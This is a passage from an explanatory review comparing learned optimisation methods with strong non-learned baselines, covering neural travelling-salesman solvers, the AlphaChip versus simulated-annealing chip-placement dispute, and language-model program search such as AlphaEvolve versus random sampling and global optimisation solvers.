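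The argument depends on which greedy rule the network is compared with, and nearest neighbour is a weak one. Farthest insertion, another simple rule, repeatedly takes the city farthest from the partial tour and inserts it where it adds the least length. In Pan and colleagues' tests it had a gap of 10.57 per cent at 500 cities and took almost no time. That is better than both the network's 13.30 per cent and the 12.11 per cent that Min and Gomes reached by keeping the best of many passes. The test instances differ, but in both sets each instance has 500 cities placed uniformly at random.

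Larger networks that choose one city at a time do much better. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) builds each tour from the network's top choices and never revises them. On a test set of unevenly spread cities, increasing the network from 6 layers to 24 and making each layer four times as wide cut the gap from 2.91 to 0.92 per cent at 500 cities, and from 3.51 to 1.36 per cent at 1,000. The largest network took 16 minutes on the 1,000-city set, against 10 hours for LKH-3, but LKH-3 reached a gap of 0.000 per cent and would have needed far less time to reach 1 per cent.

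GenSCO, a neural solver that relies on generating tours rather than on a long tree search, is the closest challenger to LKH-3. Lin and colleagues report a gap of 0.016 per cent at 500 cities in 18 seconds and 0.26 per cent at 1,000 cities in 46 seconds. At 500 cities, GenSCO is about as good as LKH-3 with 50,000 trials and takes slightly less time. The times are not directly comparable, because GenSCO ran on a high-performance GPU and LKH-3 does not use one. Even so, the small gap is strong evidence that neural solvers can produce near-optimal tours of 500 cities.

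## Reinforcement learning for chip placement against simulated annealing

Chip layouts have no single score comparable to the length of a travelling-salesman tour, which anyone can compute. Engineers judge a layout by its speed, power use and area, which they learn only after commercial software has worked on it for hours or days, and companies rarely publish their designs. These obstacles have kept a dispute over a baseline going since 2021.

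### Macro placement and the proxy cost

Engineers divide a chip into blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a group of processor cores. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components (mostly memory), and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. Wires connect these components in groups called nets. Macro placement means choosing where the macros go, without overlaps, so that the cells and wires fit well around them.

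Once the macros have their positions, commercial design software places the cells, routes the wires and measures the result. That can take up to 72 hours, far too long for a method that compares many thousands of layouts. Such methods therefore use a quick estimate, the proxy cost. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, compute it as

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

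To calculate wirelength, the software draws the smallest rectangle around the pins of each net and adds the rectangle's width and height. If a net joins pins at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the net's wirelength is 8. The software averages this over all nets and divides by the width plus height of the block. Density is the average fill of the fullest 10 per cent of squares in a grid laid over the block, and congestion is the estimated wire traffic in the most crowded 5 per cent.

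The proxy cost does not include timing. Engineers measure timing by negative slack, the amount by which a signal arrives too late. The worst negative slack is the largest of these amounts in the block, and the total negative slack is their sum.

### How AlphaChip places macros

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*, trained a neural network to place macros by reinforcement learning. Google released code for the method in 2022 under the name Circuit Training and later called it AlphaChip. One attempt at a layout goes as follows:

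1. A standard program groups the millions of cells into a few thousand clusters.
2. The network takes the macros one at a time, from largest to smallest. For each one, it gives every grid square a probability, and the method draws a square at random from those that still have room.
3. After the last macro, a simple physical model places the clusters. It treats wires as springs that pull connected parts together, and it pushes overlapping parts apart.
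4. The network receives the negative of the proxy cost as its reward. Earlier steps earn nothing.

Over many attempts, the network becomes more likely to make choices that led to high rewards. It can start with random weights or be pre-trained on other blocks. For their main results, Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks of Google's AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), then trained it further for up to six hours on each of five new blocks.

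"A graph placement methodology for fast chip design" compared its network's finished layouts with those of human engineers and of RePlAce, a non-learned program that spreads components apart like electric charges. By the paper's criteria, three of RePlAce's five layouts were unusable. The network's worst timing violation (worst negative slack) was smaller than the engineers' on all five blocks, but its total violation (total negative slack) was larger on three. The paper described the network's layouts as comparable or superior to human work in all key metrics.

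### Simulated annealing and the first comparison

Simulated annealing, the non-learned local search that did very well on the regular graphs in the independent-set dispute, dates from the 1980s and was once the leading method for chip layout. For macros, it works like this:

1. Start from a complete layout and compute its proxy cost.
2. Make a small random change, such as swapping two macros, shifting one to a neighbouring square or flipping one over.
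3. Keep the change if the cost falls. If the cost rises by Δ, keep it anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a setting called the temperature.
4. Lower T slightly and return to step 2 until the time runs out.

Suppose a change raises the cost from 0.900 to 0.902. Simulated annealing keeps it with a probability of 67 per cent at a temperature of 0.005, and 2 per cent at 0.0005. The search therefore often accepts slightly worse layouts at first, which lets it move away from poor ones, and accepts little except improvements as the temperature falls.

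Simulated annealing can use the same clusters, grid and proxy cost as AlphaChip. Comparing the two is close to a substitution test, because only the method for choosing positions changes.

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared their own reinforcement-learning network with simulated annealing. They ran annealing 80 times, using eight starting temperatures, two run lengths and five random seeds, and kept the best results. On average, annealing's layouts had 14.4 per cent more wirelength and 24.1 per cent more congestion than the network's. Counting one GPU as ten CPUs, they gave annealing 2,880 CPU-hours and the network 1,920.

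That count leaves out pre-training. By the same conversion, pre-training took about 19,200 processor-hours, or 3,840 for each of the five test blocks. Google can spread this compute over many later blocks, but in this experiment annealing used less compute. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported only proxy measures for annealing, so nobody outside Google could tell how its layouts would have done on timing or power.

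### "Stronger Baselines" and the 2023 assessment

A second team at Google, with outside co-authors, responded in 2022 with the manuscript "Stronger Baselines". According to Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), the team gave annealing two more ways to change a layout, a simple rule for choosing the starting layout, and as much computing as the network. It tested both methods on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public designs. The improved annealing usually reached a lower placement cost than the network in less time.

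Google did not approve the manuscript for publication. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that an internal committee found the manuscript's experiments did not support its claims. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which the network beat the manuscript's simulated annealing. Outsiders cannot rerun either side's experiments on the TPU blocks, which are secret, but they could check the results on the public designs.

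Google's released code did not include its annealing program, and it contained the proxy cost and the spring model only in compiled form. So Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, worked out how both functions behaved, rewrote them, and built an annealing program that followed the description in "Stronger Baselines". They ran 320 copies of the program in parallel for 12.5 hours. The main tests used three open designs, Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324), each in a 45-nanometre and a 12-nanometre manufacturing technology.

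Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in four of the six tests and shorter final wiring in five. AlphaChip had the smaller total negative slack in four. On all 17 older public designs, annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip, and RePlAce beat annealing. For one of these designs, ibm10, the estimated wirelength was 54.7 million units with AlphaChip, 37.1 million with annealing and 39.5 million with RePlAce.

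The San Diego group also found that AlphaChip's software used an input that the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. Before the network starts, the software forms the clusters using approximate positions for all components, which a commercial tool has already computed. In the group's tests, the final wiring was 7 to 10 per cent shorter with these positions than with meaningless ones.

### The critique, the reply and *Nature*'s decision

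Markov's article contains no new experiments. It compares "Stronger Baselines" with the San Diego results and concludes that AlphaChip performs worse than annealing, commercial software and human designers. Markov also argues that the *Nature* paper should have used public test designs and that its reported timing improvements are doubtful, because the network never optimises timing and timing varies a lot between runs.

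Goldie and colleagues reply that the San Diego group had tested a weakened version of their method. Their main objections were:

| Condition | *Nature* paper | San Diego group, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 blocks | None |
| Parallel programs collecting attempts | 512 | 26 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 |
| Length of training | Until progress stopped | A fixed number of iterations |
| Chip technology | Below 7 nanometres | 45 and 12 nanometres |

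"That Chip Has Sailed" argues that pre-training is the main advantage of a learned method, and compares testing the method without it to judging a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. It reports that on the Ariane processor, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. The paper also rejects the objection about using initial positions to form clusters. In its own test on one TPU block, forming the clusters without these positions changed the wirelength from 5,176 to 5,133 and left the other measures about the same.

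Markov responds that Google's own code repository had described pre-training as unnecessary for reproducing the published results. He adds that a 2022 follow-up by Google researchers found that pre-training on varied TPU blocks saved time but did not improve the final layouts.

*Nature* added a note to the paper in September 2023 warning that its performance claims were in question, and the commentary that had introduced the paper was withdrawn by its author. A year later the journal removed the note and published an addendum by Mirhoseini and colleagues. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as saying that little in the paper needed correcting. Markov objects that the addendum still provides no public version of the TPU tests. He also repeats fraud allegations from a former Google employee's lawsuit, though according to Goldie and colleagues, that employee told a Google investigator that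 he had no evidence of fraud. The journal's decision settles the paper's standing, but it does not show how the network compares with a well-built annealing program.

Most of the participants in this dispute had a stake in the answer. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the development of AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov co-wrote "Stronger Baselines" and worked for a company that sells competing software. Kahng helped create RePlAce and states in *For the Record* (2023) that he was one of the reviewers of the *Nature* paper. Given these interests, code and data that others can run are better evidence here than anyone's verdict.

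### A stronger annealing baseline and the released network

Google released a pre-trained network, the AlphaChip checkpoint, in August 2024. This allowed the San Diego group to test the objections directly in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. A peer-reviewed journal accepted the paper in December 2025.

The group also improved its own baseline with a 1994 method called "go with the winners". It runs 80 annealing searches in parallel on one server, half starting with the macros in a spiral around the edge and half with the macros packed from one corner. Nine times per run, the program drops the weaker layouts by copying the eight best to all 80 searches, which then continue independently. On the three 45-nanometre designs, this version used a quarter as many processor threads as the 2023 version. It lowered the proxy cost by up to 26 per cent, but improved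 only two of the designs.

For AlphaChip, the group raised the number of collecting programs from 26 to 256 and doubled the training from the 200 iterations suggested in Google's instructions to 400. The table gives proxy costs, where lower is better, and running times. The nanometre figures refer to the manufacturing technology.

| Design | AlphaChip from scratch | AlphaChip from checkpoint | Annealing | Hours, checkpoint | Hours, annealing |
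|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 1.057 | 0.970 | 0.878 | 64 | 11 |
| MemPool Group, 45 nm | 1.280 | 1.108 | 1.175 | 91 | 12 |
| Ariane, 12 nm | 0.704 | 0.695 | 0.692 | 37 | 10 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm | 0.940 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 51 | 9 |
| MemPool Group, 12 nm | 1.107 | 0.943 | 0.956 | 90 | 11 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 0.965 | 0.950 | 0.928 | 36 | 11 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 1.044 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 58 | 10 |
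| Google's own Ariane file, 7 nm | 0.772 | 0.761 | 0.750 | 55 | 11 |
| Google's Ariane, four copies joined | Training failed | 0.707 | 0.693 | 189 | 10 |

Annealing had the lowest cost in six of the nine combinations of the three open designs and three technologies. AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three, all on MemPool Group, by far the largest design. Annealing may have had too little time there, because the group cut the number of annealing iterations from 18,000 on Ariane to 4,500 on MemPool Group to keep every run under 12 hours.

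Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. Starting from the checkpoint lowered AlphaChip's cost by 8 to 15 per cent on BlackParrot and MemPool Group in the table, and it made training work on the fourfold Ariane, which has 532 macros. On the smaller Ariane designs the reduction was only 1 to 2 per cent. The 2023 test without pre-training therefore understated AlphaChip's performance on larger designs. But annealing still beat the pre-trained network on BlackParrot by 9 to 17 per cent.

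The group also tried pre-training its own networks on flipped and shifted copies of the design under test, as Google's follow-up recommended. This worked less well than using Google's checkpoint. On Ariane, networks trained from scratch reached a good layout in about the same time as pre-trained ones, whereas the follow-up had found that they took several times longer. On MemPool Group, pre-training succeeded with three or four different copies but failed with five or seven.

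### Compute, technology and initial positions

The hardware still differed from the *Nature* paper's, but the difference probably affects speed more than quality. The San Diego group used eight GPUs because Google's follow-up recommends that setup for the best results. With 256 data-collecting programs instead of 512, AlphaChip trained about 2.6 times more slowly than in Google's published log for Ariane. Google lists a proxy cost of 0.787 for its Ariane file. The San Diego runs reached lower costs, 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 from the checkpoint, so the group evidently ran the method properly.

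AlphaChip took more hours on the group's slower hardware than it would have at Google, but it still used far more than 2.6 times the resources of annealing. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, the group counted 21,507 processor-hours for AlphaChip from the checkpoint and 896 for annealing. At the group's cloud prices, those runs cost about $2,100 and $36. RePlAce needed 0.31 processor-hours and a commercial placer 2.64.

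The reply is only partly convincing on chip technology. The group added 7-nanometre tests, but it produced the finished layouts with an academic model of a 7-nanometre process rather than a factory's own design rules. Google's public Ariane file lacks the information needed for full routing and timing, so the group could report only proxy cost and estimated wirelength for that design. A table in the updated assessment shows no remaining gap for any of Google's criticisms. That is too generous, since nobody outside Google has tested the methods on a commercial process below 7 nanometres with final timing.

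The new experiments did support Google on initial positions. With Ariane at 7 nanometres, the final wiring was slightly shorter when the group removed the positions or set them all to one point than when it used the real ones. The group attributes the difference from its 2023 result to newer code, longer training and a different technology. Google should still have disclosed the input in its 2021 paper, but the input does not seem to explain AlphaChip's performance.

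The two sides also test different versions of the method. Goldie and colleagues now recommend placing the cell clusters with DREAMPlace, a faster and better non-learned program, instead of the spring model. The San Diego group left this version out of its main comparison to focus on the original paper's claims. It ran some tests at a reviewer's request but left them out of the journal article. Its conclusion therefore applies to the 2021 method with a 2024 checkpoint, not to everything Google might use today.

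### Proxy cost and finished layouts

A lower proxy cost is useful only if it leads to a better chip. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, the San Diego group put each method's macro positions through the same commercial software, which placed the cells and routed every wire. CMP is Cadence's commercial macro placer. The slack figures show how late signals were, so smaller is better in every column.

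| Method | Proxy cost | Wiring (m) | Power (mW) | Worst negative slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | 205 | 1,203 |
| AlphaChip from checkpoint | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 230 | 1,487 |
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 230 | 3,013 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 191 | 868 |
| CMP | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 144 | 356 |
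| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 97 | 322 |

The human expert had the best timing despite having the worst proxy cost, while annealing had the best proxy cost but the worst total negative slack. Annealing gave shorter wiring than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine tests, though AlphaChip had the smaller total negative slack in most. CMP, a commercial tool, had the shortest wiring in eight and usually finished within an hour or two. Goldie and colleagues had objected that a commercial tool from years after their paper might have borrowed from it, so the San Diego group ran the 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions of CMP on Ariane. All three produced 13 to 17 per cent less wiring than the pre-trained AlphaChip.

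The timing figures vary a lot between runs of the same method. In nine from-scratch runs on Ariane at 7 nanometres, AlphaChip's total negative slack averaged 160 nanoseconds with a standard deviation of 88. Over ten seeds, annealing averaged 94 with a standard deviation of 33. A single run per method, as in the table above, is therefore not enough to rank two methods on timing unless the difference is very large. The proxy costs varied much less, averaging 0.949 for AlphaChip and 0.926 for annealing, each with a standard deviation of 0.010.

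To measure how well the proxy predicts the finished layout, the group took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with a proxy cost below 1.0 and calculated Kendall's rank correlation between proxy cost and each final measure. This is the share of pairs of layouts that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.40 for wiring, 0.32 for power, 0.05 for worst negative slack and 0.09 for total negative slack. The layout with the lower proxy cost therefore had less wiring in about 70 per cent of pairs and less total negative slack in about 55 per cent, where chance would give 50 per cent.

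Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar study in the 2023 assessment. They called its correlations weak but positive, and noted that it covered a single old design and excluded layouts with a proxy cost above 0.9, which removed most of the group's own results. Leaving out poor layouts does tend to lower a correlation, but a strong optimiser has to choose between good layouts, so the correlation among those is the relevant one for comparing AlphaChip with annealing. They are also right that a rough training signal can still produce a good system, but annealing had the same signal, so the signal's roughness is not evidence in favour of the network.

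Proxy cost is the right measure of whether a trained network searches better than annealing, because both methods try to minimise it. Whether an engineer should use either method depends on the finished layouts, and on the open designs the commercial placer and the human experts usually produced better layouts than both methods.

### Production chips as evidence

Google's strongest evidence is that its own engineers use the method. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium, the next generation, and 7 in Google's Axion processors. They say the TPU team took a long time to trust the method and would not accept worse layouts to support a research paper. Markov suggests that companies often use their own tools even when these are inferior, and that Google may have used AlphaChip on blocks that do not limit a chip's speed.

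Checking either explanation would require data on the blocks. Repeated use in expensive chips is good evidence that the layouts were fit to manufacture, and the growing numbers make Markov's explanation less likely. But we can't tell from the counts how many layouts the engineers rejected or what another method would have produced for the same blocks.

Google ran a more informative blind test in 2020. The engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked unlabelled layouts from AlphaChip, human experts and two commercial placers, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks and lost on 4, with 3 ties. It beat the other on 15 and lost on 1, with 4 ties. This contradicts the San Diego results for CMP, possibly because the designs, technology and software settings all differed. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because licence terms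 prevent Google from publishing comparisons with named commercial products.

Annealing was not part of the blind test. Even if AlphaChip is the best tool for TPU blocks, its success could come from the clustering, the proxy cost and the heavy computing, all of which annealing can use too. According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, the production system at first used a final annealing step to adjust the network's layouts, which shortened the wires by about 1 per cent. A quick greedy step later replaced it. To show what the network contributes in production, Google would have to run its best annealing program on the same blocks and publish the results.

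### Newer placers against the same baselines

Outside Google, the evidence for learned placers is weaker. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) reports that no reinforcement-learning method finished in the top five of an open research contest that year. The San Diego group found that papers on learned placers published since 2021 mostly give results on old contest designs and do not report power or timing after routing. As of November 2025, the group knew of no published, successful independent reproduction of the *Nature* claims.

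Work in 2026 has moved away from AlphaChip's original method. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) attributes AlphaChip's need for so many training attempts to its reward, which arrives only after the last macro is placed. It also notes that the usual proxy leaves out things a good layout depends on, such as power delivery and the empty margin around each macro. It therefore learns a reward from human experts' layouts and trains the network on that. This addresses the weak link between the proxy and final quality, but makes the result depend on access to expert layouts, which companies rarely release.

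*Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) improves layouts by evolutionary search and then adjusts the most important macros. Its survey of learned placers includes MaskRegulate (2024), which refines a complete layout, as annealing does, instead of placing macros one at a time. MaskRegulate aims to improve power and timing as well as wirelength.

In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Chip Macro Placement*, a Stanford student project, Hagenlocker, Herrmann and Schreyögg go further in combining the two approaches. They start from a layout by RePlAce and improve it with a search in which small learned models choose chains of moves. On a suite of 17 designs, their system beat annealing on every design and RePlAce on 16. They know of no earlier learned placer that had beaten RePlAce on the suite's overall proxy cost.

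The search starts from RePlAce's layout, so the win over RePlAce measures the gain from refining that layout. Any decent local search would achieve some of that gain. Replacing the learned models with non-learned ones would show how much of it depends on learning. Annealing that also starts from RePlAce's layout would be a harder baseline to beat than annealing from a simple spiral.

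## Language-model program search against random sampling and off-the-shelf solvers

A macro-placement network learns from many attempts at one kind of task, but a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text and code, can write programs for many different tasks without further training. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses this ability to look for better solutions to open problems in mathematics and engineering.

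### How the evolutionary loop works

One of its test problems is to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A solution is a list of 78 numbers, two coordinates and a radius for each circle. Good solutions are hard to find, but checking one is easy. For example, with only two circles, centred at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7), the sides of the square limit each radius to 0.3, and the radii can add up to at most 0.566, the distance between the centres. Moving the centres to (0.293, 0.293) and (0.707, 0.707) raises the maximum sum to 0.586.

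AlphaEvolve has the language model write programs that produce such lists. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any program. The system then repeats four steps:

1. Pick some of the better programs from a database.
2. Put them in a prompt and ask the language model for a changed version.
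3. Run the new program and score its output.
4. Add it to the database if it scores well.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, mostly in what they call search mode. In this mode, each program is a search method that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

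AlphaEvolve's code is not public. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) presents an open alternative from Sakana AI that aims to need fewer programs. The system favours high-scoring programs with few offspring so far, rejects near-copies before running them, and sends more requests to whichever language model has recently helped most. Within 150 programs, it found a better packing of 26 circles than AlphaEvolve had.

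In language-model program search, the language model is the learned component, and people wrote the search loop around it. Earlier substitution tests kept a search and replaced its network. Researchers have tested these newer systems by keeping the model and removing most of the loop, and also by replacing both with a conventional solver.

### Random sampling on nine AlphaEvolve problems

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two baselines in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Independent random sampling sends the same prompt to the language model many times and keeps the best program. Sequential conditioned sampling writes programs in batches of 20. From the second batch on, each prompt also includes three randomly chosen programs from the previous batch that ran without errors, along with their scores. The method starts over after ten batches. Neither baseline favours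 high-scoring programs until it picks the final one.

The comparison used nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. Each baseline and ShinkaEvolve had a budget of $20 per problem for language-model use, and all got the same short prompt with little expert knowledge. The baselines used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ShinkaEvolve used it together with two cheaper Gemini models. The AlphaEvolve figures are its published results, and the budget behind them is unknown.

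| Problem | Better | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
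| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points | Lower | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

The sequential baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and the independent baseline did so on four. Both baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs at once. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so luck may have decided individual results. The overall result is still fairly convincing, partly because Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, Gideoni did an internship there, and Lange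 helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs.

AlphaEvolve's results were harder to match. On four problems (the uncertainty inequality, the distance ratio, the Heilbronn triangles and the circles), the sequential baseline beat the earlier record and equalled or passed AlphaEvolve. On the other five, neither baseline reached the pre-AlphaEvolve record, and ShinkaEvolve reached it on only one, the second autocorrelation inequality. The largest shortfall was on the kissing number, the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. Gideoni and colleagues observe that language models tend to build such arrangements from scratch instead of extending a known one.

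The number of problems on which simple baselines matched or beat ShinkaEvolve fell between versions of this work. The workshop paper, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), reported seven for the sequential baseline. The abstract on the conference website reported eight for random sampling. The full paper reports six for the sequential baseline and four for the independent one. The counts against AlphaEvolve stayed at four for the sequential baseline and two for the independent one.

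The budget may explain part of the change. If programs generated beyond the $20 limit are counted, the sequential baseline also matches ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, which would bring the baseline's count back to seven. Gideoni and colleagues also adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults were not competitive with the baselines. If they did so only for the full paper, that tuning would also explain some of the fall.

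Lange and colleagues had made a similar comparison on circle packing, and random sampling did worst. Their random sampling always asked the model to edit the same starting program and gave it no feedback, whereas Gideoni and colleagues asked for complete new programs. Random sampling can be a weak or a strong baseline, depending on what is sampled.

### Hints and problem formulation

Part of a system's success comes from how a person sets up the problem. Once the centres of the circles are fixed, the conditions on the radii are linear, as in the two-circle example, so a standard method can find the best radii exactly, leaving only 52 of the 78 numbers to search for. When Gideoni and colleagues put a function that does this in the prompt, independent sampling reached 2.63598 in 1,000 programs, equal to ShinkaEvolve's best result.

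Hints can also make results worse. The expert prompt that Lange and colleagues wrote for this problem helped ShinkaEvolve when it started from its usual program. All three runs reached 2.63598 with the prompt, but only one of three did without it. The same prompt lowered the result of independent sampling to 2.626 and of sequential sampling to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt corrects errors typical of ShinkaEvolve. Giving every method the same prompt therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, just as identical search settings were unfair to some of the travelling-salesman heat maps.

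The formulation of the problem can matter even more. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the frequencies that make up the function. For a certain class of functions, the two cannot both stop being negative very close to zero. The problem is to find the lower limit on the product of the distances at which they stop. Every function in the class gives an upper bound on this limit, so a smaller product is better.

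Mathematicians had built functions from four terms and, with the best coefficients they found, got a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept the four terms and reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then all reached 0.3482 for the same $20, so the choice of search method made no difference. The new formulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve had.

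Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is designing a good search space, which experts do, and that the search itself is secondary. This fits the problems on which all the methods reach the same value, but it fits the kissing number and the sums and differences of sets less well, since AlphaEvolve did far better there than the other three methods. The experiment also did not test whether a language model could have proposed the eight terms itself, because a person had fixed the number of terms in the evaluator.

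### Agent scaffolds and programming contests

Researchers also use program search to design agent scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. Gideoni and colleagues used three methods to design scaffolds for the AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 questions: ShinkaEvolve, an older system called ADAS, and independent sampling of 50 scaffolds. For each method, they took the scaffold that did best on the 2024 contest, with three attempts per question, and tested it on the 2025 contest.

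The accuracy of every automatically designed scaffold fell by more than 10 per cent between the two contests. The accuracy of a hand-designed scaffold that asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer fell by only about 5 per cent, and this scaffold was the most accurate on the 2025 questions. The later contest was probably harder, but that affected every scaffold.

The extra loss comes from selecting on noise, as with the best of 25 layers in the depression study. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes over 60 attempts per question to reduce the standard deviation of a scaffold's measured accuracy to half a point. With three attempts, the standard deviation would be a little over 2 points, so the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would appear about 5 points better than it is. Independent sampling chose a better scaffold when the most promising ones were re-tested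 with more attempts and compared on their whole distributions of scores. That scaffold did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which a person could code in a few lines.

Gideoni and colleagues added ALE-Bench LITE in a later revision of their paper. It consists of ten programming contest tasks in which programs compete to find good solutions to hard optimisation problems. Lange and colleagues had started ShinkaEvolve from strong existing programs and improved them by about 2.3 per cent on average, mostly with changes that stayed close to the originals. Gideoni and colleagues allowed each method 50 programs per task on identical machines, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten tasks. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve wastes samples on partial edits, or that its strictly sequential search gets stuck on poor paths.

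This comparison scored the methods on the same public test cases they had searched on. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) re-scored programs from four evolutionary systems on the contests' private test cases. Two of the systems had overfitted to the public cases on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one task, ShinkaEvolve gained on the public cases but lost 1,610 rating points on the private ones. The eight wins might therefore look different on private cases.

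Pelleriti and colleagues also examined the edits made in 121 runs, and their findings help to explain why loops add so little. The most common edit adjusted a numerical setting. About 30 per cent of the added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. Each run had 100 steps, but typically only six edits led from the starting program to the best one on mathematical tasks, and only four on contest tasks.

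Feedback is more useful in machine-learning competitions. Programs there almost never run without errors at first, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a debugging step to both baselines. With that step, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on only two of ten tasks, while sequential sampling did so on six.

### General-purpose solvers on the packing problems

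Circle packing needs no language model if someone can write it as formulas. With centre (x_i, y_i) and radius r_i for circle i, the task is to maximise Σ r_i subject to

r_i ≤ x_i ≤ 1 − r_i and r_i ≤ y_i ≤ 1 − r_i for every circle, and

(x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)² ≥ (r_i + r_j)² for every pair.

A global optimisation solver accepts such formulas directly. It looks for good solutions and tries to prove that none is better. It divides the possible values into regions, calculates a limit on how good a solution in each region could be, and discards the regions that cannot beat the best solution found so far. These solvers are a non-learned baseline because they contain no trained model of the problem, although decades of engineering went into them.

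Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, gave three families of AlphaEvolve's problems to two unmodified solvers, the commercial Xpress and the open-source SCIP. They checked the solutions with AlphaEvolve's own validation code and improved five of its results:

| Task | Better | AlphaEvolve | Solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
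| Squared distance ratio, 16 points in the plane | Lower | 12.88927 | 12.88924 |
| Squared distance ratio, 14 points in space | Lower | 4.16585 | 4.16578 |
| Sum of radii, 32 circles in a square | Higher | 2.93794 | 2.93957 |
| Side of a hexagon holding 11 unit hexagons | Lower | 3.93010 | 3.92485 |
| Side of a hexagon holding 12 unit hexagons | Lower | 3.94192 | 3.94165 |

The gains are tiny, at most about 0.13 per cent, but many advances in packing are also tiny. For the 16 points, the solvers' value matches the 12.88923 that ShinkaEvolve and both sampling baselines reached, apart from rounding. AlphaEvolve had probably found the same arrangement but not refined it to the last decimals.

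In an extended study, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) lowered the 11-hexagon result further, to 3.92451. They also improved 20 other polygon packings, some of which had stood for over a decade, and a 1998 packing of 11 cubes.

The hexagon results in the first paper often took only minutes with default settings. In the extended study, the solvers typically came within 1 per cent of the best known value in 3 seconds for circles in a square and 18 minutes for polygons. These are not the times needed to set a record, because the AlphaEvolve results were much closer than 1 per cent to the solvers' new results. The standard runs lasted up to 10,000 seconds, after 5,000 seconds of searching from random starting points, and the best results came from five different solver setups.

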